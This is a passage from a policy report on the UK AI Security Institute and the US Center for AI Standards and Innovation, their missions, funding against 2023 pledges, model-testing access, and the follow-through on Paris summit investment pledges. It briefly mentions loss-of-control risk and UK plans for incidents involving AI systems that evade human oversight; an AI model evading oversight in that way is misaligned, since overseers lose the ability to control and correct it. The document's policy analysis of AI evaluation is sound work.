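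The institute was promised few powers. It was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its inability to block a dangerous model in 2026 is therefore a weakness of the original design, not a broken government commitment.

### What changed with the British name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. His department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

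Kyle gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an organisation to deal with the most serious risks. Other programmes in his department would handle bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports methods of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models from any country.

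Ministers were less convincing when they denied that anything had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and the government described security as the priority the team had "always focussed on" in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). But bias was plainly part of the plan in 2023. Free speech was not one of the four areas, although tests for disinformation could touch on it, so disclaiming it was probably more of a political signal than a cut.

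The institute's record gives ministers some support. The joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the renaming, did not cover bias. If that test was typical, the institute was already focused mostly on severe risks, and Kyle made official a choice that its staff had largely made. It would also mean that the broad promise of 2023 was at risk before he acted.

| Test area promised in 2023 | Position since the renaming |
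|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion | Continues, with a new team on crime and published results on hacking and persuasion |
| Harm to society, including bias, privacy and discrimination | No focus on bias; some research on wider social effects remains |
| Strength of safeguards | Continues; testers have reported weaknesses to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Loss of control | Continues, and ministers now plan for incidents involving autonomous agents |

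The second row is the only clear loss, and that cut was not total. The trade association for British technology companies, techUK (2025), still mentioned societal impact in its May 2025 summary of the institute's research agenda.

### The charge that Britain abandoned safety

Some observers took the new name as a retreat. Meyer's (2025) article in Fortune was headlined *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Other experts saw a pivot from safety to national security.

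The critics are right that something was lost when work on bias moved to another programme. Biased decisions by AI systems can harm people now, while some of the risks the institute still works on have yet to cause a disaster. The move also changes who does the work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge may produce good methods for reducing discrimination, but Kyle did not say that anyone there would test frontier models before release, which was the institute's special contribution.

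It is much harder to show that Britain abandoned work on severe risks. Kyle's letter cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The government had already included both safety and security in the institute's scope in the 2023 paper.

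The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the large technology companies, was also worried by the British institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could endanger national security. The partnership fits the founding plan, since the government had argued in 2023 that only states could run tests requiring very sensitive knowledge. But a government that wants to use a model has a reason to hope it passes the institute's tests. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A different unit negotiated it, but the same department was responsible for both that unit and the institute testing Anthropic's models.

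### What the British institute has published since

The AI Security Institute's publications since 2025 are the best evidence against the charge of abandonment. The institute says its first Frontier AI Trends Report brought together two years of model testing, and it published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion, one of the subjects from 2023, concerns both security and harm to society, so the narrower focus has not excluded every social question.

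Its work on hacking has informed ministers directly. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute had published the finding in May, and most of the newest models were well above the trend. A minister could tell Parliament how fast a dangerous ability was growing and cite the government's own tests, which is close to what the founders meant by minimising surprise.

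The joint British and American report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet described how one product on sale had performed. A trends report shows where the technology is heading but may not show which company released a model with weak safeguards. An institute that published only trends reports would help ministers plan ahead but would be less useful to anyone trying to hold a company to its promises.

The AI Security Institute has also published an account of its own failure, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After the July 2026 cyber test that affected a real software project, staff paused their highest-risk cyber evaluations and reconsidered how they designed them. They resumed most of the work around the end of September. The pause reduced testing for several weeks, but the decision to stop and explain why suggests that the institute has not given up on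 safety.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators run their tests with Inspect, software that the British institute developed and lets anyone use. The paper also credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

### Closer to the prime minister, still without powers

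In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government broke up the technology department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also describes a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Two months later the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, became the taskforce's security adviser as well, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

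This should help a serious finding reach the prime minister quickly. It also brings the testers closer to a taskforce whose job includes using AI for economic growth, so they may find it harder to publish results that embarrass the government. Specialists who need each other may also end up working together less. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that cyber policy had gone to a different department, although the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre depend on close collaboration.

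The AI Security Institute says its mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is broader than the institute's name, since it doesn't mention crime or national security. A future minister could bring back work on bias without changing the mission statement.

Ministers have begun to treat loss of control of AI as a practical problem. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes plans to examine legal protection for essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

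But the institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's "invaluable work" and listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or restrict their deployment. The MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

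Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from the 17 days in autumn 2026 when the White House's request interrupted British access. They want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test and certify AI systems. It could, for example, help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. A wider remit might make the institute more secure, but it would depart further from the promise of 2023 than the change of name did. If the institute helped British testing firms win contracts, it would be serving an industry as well as the public, and it could do that well while learning less about the most dangerous unreleased models.

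### How the American mission changed

The American institute began with similarly broad aims. When the British institute launched in 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that joint work by the two would help develop safety standards, build the capacity to test advanced models and align AI safety policy around the world.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would replace the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for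 AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

In 2025 the word "demonstrable" could have excluded loss of control, because the evidence for that risk was then mostly laboratory results and argument. Lutnick's examples left it out, whereas Kyle had explicitly kept it in view when he renamed the British institute four months earlier. The American wording is less restrictive now that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 has demonstrated at least part of the danger, but it still does not require the centre to study loss of control.

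Lutnick justified the change by saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators, CIO Dive reported. His complaint fits a regulator better than an institute to which companies had voluntarily given access. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was supposed to uphold national security standards without limiting innovators by them. Carvao interpreted the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

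Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would also pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025), the centre's parent agency, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Companies may share more with an office with an interest in their success, but such an office may also be slower to publish a result that damages one of them.

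Not all supporters of the old institute were alarmed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Although the new name suggested otherwise, the evidence favoured that view for about a year, as the centre kept finding flaws in products and signed testing agreements with three more companies.

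### When the American reports stopped

The more serious break came in June 2026, when the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The administration has also kept private its framework for testing models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group.

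An institute can focus on national security and still publish some of its results. The two governments published joint findings in 2024, and Britain's institute, which now has "security" in its name, has continued to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could help criminals, and companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model if its weaknesses stay private.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026, the government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. The story refers to the centre by yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

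Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a link to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Britain has also moved its institute closer to the head of government, so proximity alone is a poor reason to assume interference. The American arrangement is more troubling because it is informal and the centre no longer publishes reports that would let outsiders notice a softened conclusion.

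The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The American centre still appears to run equivalent tests, but its results stay inside the government. Officials can use them to protect federal systems, but a hospital cannot use them to choose a safer model, and nobody outside government can use them to show that a company has broken its own framework. On the available evidence, the United States has stopped providing much of the public benefit that Raimondo described.

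### The other institutes and the international network

The leaders who met in Seoul in 2024 wanted national institutes to work together in an international network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like the British one, often with British help. That figure may be inaccurate, because they link it to a British announcement that leaders had agreed to launch the network, and those leaders represented ten countries, including Britain, and the EU. Agreeing to join a network also does not show that a government has hired testers or examined a model.

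Governments' interest varied from the beginning. When Britain launched its institute in 2023, Japan and Canada welcomed it, while the German government said only that it was "interestedly taking notice". Singapore went furthest and agreed to develop tools with Britain for evaluating frontier models. It assigned the work to an existing agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. This is a sensible way for a small country to begin, because the agency already has staff and a budget. However, AI testing then has to compete with the agency's other duties.

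The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Powers alone are a poor basis for ranking the two, because a regulator that can compel a company to answer still needs people who can tell whether the answer is right. The British institute has spent three years building that expertise. Both bodies would be more useful if the institute had some of the AI Office's powers and the AI Office had some of the institute's expertise.

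A network can help by making results comparable. Two institutes may reach different conclusions about the same model because one gave it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. If both run the same tests under the same conditions, they can tell whether the difference lies in the model or the method. Using Inspect in common makes this easier, and a country with a small team can reuse tests that it could not develop on its own.

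Cooperation of that kind requires members to have access to the same models. The White House's September 2026 request temporarily prevented this, even though the US and British governments had both backed the network in Seoul. According to the Cabinet Office, British evaluations of the latest models had resumed by 12 October, after work with the developers and the US government. If the US government can interrupt access for its closest testing partner, institutes in smaller countries have little reason to expect better treatment, and they may have to concentrate on models that are already public.

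## Budgets and staff of the institutes compared with the pledges

Britain plans to spend an average of about £61 million a year on its AI Security Institute for the rest of the decade, not counting an extra £120 million announced in October 2026. That probably keeps the 2023 funding promise, but ministers worded the promise so loosely that it depends on how one reads it. Britain is still the clearest test of a funding pledge, because its government put in writing how long the money would last. The institute now has more than three times as many technical staff as in spring 2024.

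### What Britain promised to pay

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million in "initial start-up funding" for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. This was in addition to £900 million for computing, according to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. In the government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered in late October, Rishi Sunak said Britain had "already invested" the £100 million. The taskforce was only six months old, so he probably meant that the government had committed the money, not that it had spent it.

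A week later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In the founding paper, the UK government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute shows it still needs that level of public money. The paper does not give the 2024–25 amount. A later government could therefore pay less without breaking the promise, although it ought to explain why the institute's needs had fallen.

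The simplest way to get a yearly figure is to assume that the £100 million covered the two financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25 equally:

£100 million ÷ 2 years = £50 million a year

Ministers presented the £100 million as a single initial investment, so the yearly sum seems unlikely to be the full amount. But splitting it equally between the two years may give too low a figure, because a new team usually spends less in its first year, while it is still hiring. If the taskforce had £30 million in the first year and £70 million in the second, the promise would be worth £70 million a year.

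The taskforce had a wider job than the institute. It was also meant to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI industry, work that stayed with the technology department. Some of the original £100 million may have paid for those duties.

### What Britain has planned since

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute until July 2026, published its research budgets in October 2025. DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government had announced £240 million in its June 2025 Spending Review, which is the same money as the four £60 million allocations.

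In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no time period for this money. The table is based on the assumption that all of it will arrive by March 2030.

| Reading of the promise, or plan | Total for the five years 2025–26 to 2029–30 | Average per year |
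|---|---|---|
| Promise, if the taskforce's 2024–25 funding was £50 million | £250 million | £50 million |
| Promise, if it was £100 million | £500 million | £100 million |
| Plan of October 2025 | £306 million | £61 million |
| The same plan with the extra £120 million | £426 million | £85 million |

Before the extra £120 million, the plan exceeded the low reading of the promise by £56 million and fell £194 million short of the high one. It would have matched the promise almost exactly if the taskforce's 2024–25 funding had been about £61 million, which is quite possible. With the extra money, Britain keeps the promise on any reading up to £85 million a year. If that money is spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will receive £100 million in each of them, but the five-year total will still be below the high reading.

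All of these figures are plans. DSIT warns that its figures may not match what it finally spends, because it can move money between years and programmes. The figures will also be harder to check now that the institute has left DSIT, because readers will have to look in another department's accounts for the actual spending to compare with the £60 million planned for 2026–27.

### The effect of inflation

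The founding paper promised an annual amount without saying that it would rise with prices, so a flat cash sum satisfies the wording. It still buys less each year. At 2 per cent inflation, the Bank of England's target, the £60 million planned for 2029–30 would be worth:

£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £55.4 million in 2025–26 prices

That is 16 per cent less than the institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26. At 3 per cent inflation the cut would be 19 per cent. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations", but this is hard to reconcile with a budget that falls by 9 per cent in cash in the first year and then loses value every year.

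The plan compares better with the low reading of the promise. The £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth less than the original £50 million only if prices rose by more than 3.7 per cent a year from 2024–25. If the extra £120 million were spread evenly over the four years from April 2026, it would raise the yearly budget to £90 million. With inflation at 3 per cent, that would be worth about £80 million in 2025–26 prices by the end of the decade.

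The October 2025 plan also shows how the institute ranked among the government's priorities a year before the extra money. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow in real terms, and annual funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science, was to rise from £220 million to £400 million. The institute's budget was flat, at about 0.4 per cent of the £58.5 billion total. The National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for quantities such as mass and time, was to get more than twice as much as the institute.

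### Staff

The founding paper set no target for staff numbers, but the institute has grown quickly. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in government in June 2023, DSIT employed one AI researcher. About a year later, the AI Safety Institute had over 30 technical researchers. By the time of DSIT's 2025–26 annual report (DSIT, 2026), it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The last two staff figures may not be directly comparable, since "technical staff" could include engineers who do no research.

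In December 2023 DSIT's top official, Sarah Munby, told MPs that about 120 people worked in the department's dedicated AI teams, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). That figure covered the whole department's AI staff, including people who worked on policy and supported regulators, so treating it as the institute's headcount would wrongly suggest that the institute had barely grown since.

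The £66 million budget works out at £660,000 for each of the 100 technical staff, but this is a poor guide to pay because the budget may also have to cover managers, computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers. At the Seoul summit, Britain announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks, and it later opened a first phase worth £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. In March 2025 the UK government opened a separate £5 million fund offering researchers up to £200,000 each. The AI Security Institute now puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. This suggests that Britain has followed through on the Seoul grants, though that total may include money that researchers have not yet received.

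In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. The minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's agreements with other countries and its role coordinating the international network, but gave no budget or staff figures.

### Why budgets are a poor way to rank institutes

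Sunak and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, both said Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Such claims are hard to test because institutes pay for different things and get some of what they need for free.

Computing is the largest item missing from the British figures. In the founding paper, the government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government funds those machines separately. An institute that had to rent equivalent computing power would need a bigger budget to do the same work.

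Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, since a company can supply its own model for less than it charges customers. They also make a public laboratory dependent on two of the developers whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

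Staff on loan cause a similar problem. In 2023, companies and charities expressed interest in sending people to the British institute, and the government was developing arrangements for this. If the original employer keeps paying, the institute gains an expert whose salary does not appear in its budget. The expert may also expect to return to a company whose model the institute is testing, so a higher headcount does not always mean a more independent institute.

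Other countries' institutes are even harder to separate from the organisations around them. A cut to support staff at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, could slow the centre's work even if its own budget stayed the same. In Singapore, where an existing agency does the testing, staff may split their time between AI and other duties. The EU's AI Office has to enforce the law as well as assess models, so its total staff would overstate its capacity for testing.

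The AI Office also shows how long a new body can take to become functional. In December 2023 Donelan told MPs that, from what she had heard in Brussels, the office would not be fully functional for two to three years. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, two years and eight months later. Britain avoided some of that delay by building its institute around a team it already had.

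Shared tools such as Britain's Inspect software also distort the comparison, because a country that relies on them may get more testing from a small budget than Britain got from the same amount in 2023.

### How large the sums are

The two-day Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about 46% of the institute's planned annual budget of £60 million.

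The companies the institute tests deal in much larger sums. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, only just large enough for the main duties in California's SB 53, takes in more than six times that. The model credits promised to the biosecurity lab could be worth more than three years of the institute's funding under the October 2025 plan.

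A rough ceiling on the average cost of a test comes from adding the original £100 million to the £66 million for 2025–26 and dividing by the 30 models tested:

£166 million ÷ 30 = about £5.5 million per model

The true average must be lower if the institute spent no more than planned, because it tested more than 30 models and also paid for research and grants. But the figure excludes free computing, and an average doesn't show the difference between a quick set of automated questions and a long attempt to make a model carry out a cyberattack.

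### Whether money or access limits testing more

A larger budget can change a test's results. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget evaluations may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It wanted anyone reading a result to consider how much computing power the testers had used.

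Suppose a model breaks into a protected system in 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Testers who can afford only ten attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the model succeed, so they will probably report that it failed. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent. The smaller test would therefore probably understate how dangerous the model is in the hands of an attacker who can pay for 300 attempts.

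As models become able to work for longer without help, testing each one thoroughly takes more computing and more staff time to check the results. On a flat budget, the institute could keep testing the same number of models but learn less about each. It therefore needs the extra £120 million to test models adequately, and the money would be most useful if the institute could spend some of it on fewer, deeper tests.

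The worst known interruption to British testing followed the White House's request of September 2026 and was not caused by a lack of money. Doubling the institute's budget would not have brought it the models any sooner, and a larger budget could not have made American officials resume publishing CAISI's results.

Access limits testing before release more than money does, because testers cannot test a model they do not have. Once they have it, how much they find depends on time and computing, and a shortage of either can make the other worse. If a company hands over a model five days before launch, testers must run many attempts at once, which takes more computers and staff than running them over a month. Publishing the days of access and the computing used alongside each result would let Parliament see whether the institute needed a larger budget or earlier access.

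## Whether the money announced in Paris arrived

A small part of the money announced in Paris has led to contracts, but most of it has no public record beyond the original announcement. The largest French project, an Emirati-backed computing campus at Fouju, near Paris, has permits and a power contract for a first phase that is probably worth about €8.5 billion of the €50 billion announced. The cloud company Fluidstack reportedly pulled out of a €10 billion site, and the EU's scheme for very large computing sites was still at the launch stage in November 2026.

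### Five stages of a funding promise

| Stage | What it means | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Someone has named a sum in public, perhaps in a non-binding memorandum | A speech or press release |
| Legally committed | An investor, lender or government has a legal duty to provide the money | A loan or shareholder agreement, a budget |
| Contracted | The project has ordered particular work, equipment or power | Signed contracts with builders and suppliers |
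| Paid out | The money has reached the people doing the work | Audited accounts |
| Built or operating | The promised thing exists and works | Inspection, power use, customers |

Projects don't always go through the stages in order, since a developer may sign for electricity before its lenders commit. Parts of one project can also be at different stages. If a developer orders a substation for a €50 billion campus, only the price of the substation counts as contracted.

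Money described as "paid out" may not have reached its final recipients. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, noted a large cash surplus in the accounts that hold money for state investment programmes. The state had released that money, but no company or laboratory had received it yet.

The French government's *Bilan financier du programme France 2030 et des Programmes d’investissement d’avenir (PIA)* (2026), a quarterly statement of accounts, puts these programmes at €111 billion over 15 years. President Emmanuel Macron announced almost the same amount, €109 billion of private investment, on the eve of the Paris summit, but no comparable accounts are known for that money.

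### Old plans and double counting

Governments can make a summit total look larger by presenting an old plan as new. The Fouju campus has been in the news at least three times. The local authority's timeline starts with a partnership between France and the United Arab Emirates on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The partners then announced their joint venture at Choose France, a yearly investment summit, according to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). In June 2026 they announced an expansion. Adding up the totals from each event could count the same buildings more than once.

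Double counting also happens when one total contains another. The EU's €200 billion InvestAI headline already includes the €150 billion from the AI Champions group. Adding all the Paris headlines gives:

€109 billion + €150 billion + €200 billion = €459 billion

Without the repeated €150 billion, the sum falls to €309 billion. It could be as low as €200 billion if every French project is also counted in the European total.

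The same money can also appear at several points in a supply chain. Mistral is both a shareholder in the Fouju campus and its first customer. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large organisations, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, have bought future computing capacity from Mistral. If some of that capacity is at Fouju, an analyst who added the customers' payments, Mistral's rent and the cost of construction would count some of the money three times.

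### What was in the €109 billion

The €109 billion figure was less firm than it sounded. Macron gave no end date beyond the "coming years", Desmarais reported. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) described "intentions" by the Canadian investor Brookfield to spend €20 billion, and Emirati money that "might total" €50 billion. Yet a summit speech published on Vie publique, a French government website, already described the whole €109 billion as "confirmed". *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a student report from the École de guerre économique, later called it "mobilised".

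SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) put the Emirati share at €30 billion to €50 billion. If the €109 billion total assumes €50 billion from the Emirates, an investment of €30 billion would reduce it to €89 billion. Some of the money is also public, because Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is one of the four partners in the Fouju campus.

Brookfield's €20 billion pledge was to run until 2030, with €15 billion of it for data centres, according to the business site Managers. Based on public evidence, the pledge is still at the announced stage. Brookfield may have spent some of the money through companies it owns, but nobody can check unless it names the projects.

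Fluidstack made one of the summit's most specific promises when it signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers for a one-gigawatt supercomputer. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reported that the first phase would cost €10 billion and start operating in 2026, and that there was "strong interest" from financial partners.

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped the site, at Bosquel in northern France, after winning several larger contracts and shifting its focus to the United States. It had also left a second project, linked to Mistral, south of Paris. According to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), the authorities had reopened the Bosquel site to other bidders but had not chosen one. Kavanagh (2026), in *Fluidstack withdraws from France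 AI factory as it prioritises the US*, also relied on media reports, so the two accounts may share one source, though the reopening of the site makes that source more credible.

The memorandum does not seem to have stopped Fluidstack from leaving, even though ministers' signatures made it look like a commitment. Another developer could use the land, so Bosquel may still get a data centre. If it does, the new investor's money should replace Fluidstack's €10 billion in the total.

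A much smaller project, Mistral's 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, is further along. Mistral chose the site in the month of the summit, although it is unclear whether the €109 billion includes the project. Quartz reported that seven banks had lent the company $830 million for the data centre, which will use 13,800 Nvidia chips. The loan is legally committed and equals less than 1 per cent of the €109 billion. The site was due to open in the second quarter of 2026. In a 2026 post, Nvidia described it as still under construction but said that an earlier Mistral installation was already running.

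### From announcement to electricity at Fouju

The AI campus in Fouju, a village of about 650 people, is the best-documented project from the Paris announcements. Most of the dates below come from the *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline by the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux.

| Date | Step | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | France and the UAE announce an AI partnership | Announced |
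| 19 May 2025 | MGX (an Emirati fund), Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announce a joint venture | Announced, with named investors |
| October–November 2025 | Public consultation | – |
| 26 January 2026 | Contract for a grid connection | Contracted, for power |
| 30 April–30 May 2026 | Public inquiry | – |
| 1 June 2026 | Mistral reserves up to 200 megawatts | Contracted, for a customer |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits | – |
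| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase | – |
| September 2026 | Listed start of work | Construction, if it began on time |
| End of 2027 | First 240 megawatts of grid power due | – |
| Early 2028 | First three data centres due | Built or operating |

France's grid operator, RTE, agreed to provide 240 megawatts of power by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). Those amounts are 17 per cent and 50 per cent of the 1,400 megawatts the design allows for. The contract, as RTE describes it, gives no date for reaching full capacity.

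The contract was the first under a fast-track procedure for large electricity users, which France announced at the Paris summit. The energy regulator approved the procedure that spring. France clearly delivered on this announcement, and the procedure cost far less than the headline investments.

The CNDP (2026), France's national commission for public consultations, described a plan for about a dozen data centres on roughly 70 hectares. Residents had practical objections. TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report, mentions 613 backup generators, 680 cooling systems and a protest picnic that about 100 people attended. The mayor expected millions of euros a year in new revenue for the village, whose current budget is €650,000.

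Opponents had filed six legal challenges by late October 2026, according to Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. Atlantico's opinion piece *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026) presented them as blocking the project. That may overstate their effect, because a legal challenge in France does not automatically suspend a permit. But lenders often wait for such cases to end, so the challenges could delay the money even if building is lawful.

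**Finance.** AFP puts the campus at €50 billion, while RCR Wireless' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners* puts it at €8.5 billion. The grid contract suggests an explanation. If the cost rises in proportion to power, the first 240 megawatts would cost:

€50 billion × 240 ÷ 1,400 = €8.6 billion

The smaller figure is therefore probably the cost of the first phase. If so, about €41 billion of the announced total depends on later phases. The partners have not published how much each has agreed to pay or has paid so far, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is legally committed, even for the first phase.

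World Construction Network reported that the builder Eiffage has a contract for a substation at the AI campus. The local timeline lists work as starting in September 2026, but its heading dates the first phase of construction to 2027–2028. Archaeologists were also due to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The early work may therefore be site preparation. The project is still roughly on its original schedule, as *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus* (Che, 2025) reported in May 2025 that it should start up by 2028.

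The partners announced an expansion before the first site, at Fouju, had a building permit. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) reported a national goal of up to three gigawatts and a second site that would double the initial investment. The expansion belongs at the announced stage, regardless of any progress at Fouju.

### The EU's €200 billion

InvestAI's €200 billion target is a total that the European Commission hopes to "mobilise" by using its own contribution to attract a much larger amount from companies. The Commission's share includes €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training advanced models.

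Euronews' *L’UE lance l’initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026) reported the launch of the gigafactory scheme in late November 2026, 21 months after the Paris summit, and said it could mobilise over €30 billion. That is more than the original €20 billion, but the increase is only a forecast. The scheme will reach the contracted stage when the winning companies sign for particular sites, and a timetable like Fouju's would put the first operating gigafactory near the end of the decade.

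The private €150 billion is harder to track. A company could count a data centre it would have built anyway, and nobody could remove it from the total without a list of projects and the dates their owners approved them. The Commission could ask for such a list as a condition of using the €200 billion figure.

### Current AI, ROOST and the sustainability coalition

Current AI, one of the smaller Paris promises, was announced with an initial $400 million, 16 per cent of the foundation's $2.5 billion target. Some donors may have signed binding agreements, while others may only have stated an intention. Annual accounts that separated pledges, money received and grants paid would show how much has arrived. The foundation exists, but until such accounts are available, the full $400 million can be counted only as announced.

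ROOST's promise of free safety tools is one of the easiest Paris commitments to check, because a small company can try to install the tools and see whether they work. The number of services using them would be better evidence than the number of partners on ROOST's website, though a service might install a tool but lack the staff to review what it finds.

The coalition on sustainable AI announced no large sum, so tracking funding is of little use in assessing it. It should be judged on whether its members publish comparable figures for the energy and water their systems use, rather than on how many members it adds.

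| Promise | Headline | Furthest stage with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati-backed campus | €30–50 billion | Parts of the first phase contracted; the rest announced |
| Brookfield | €20 billion | Announced |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | Reportedly withdrawn |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | Announced; gigafactory scheme launched |
| Current AI | $400 million, target $2.5 billion | Foundation launched; payments unconfirmed |
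| ROOST | No large sum | Organisation launched; use of the tools unconfirmed |
| Sustainable AI coalition | No large sum | Coalition launched; no investment to trace |

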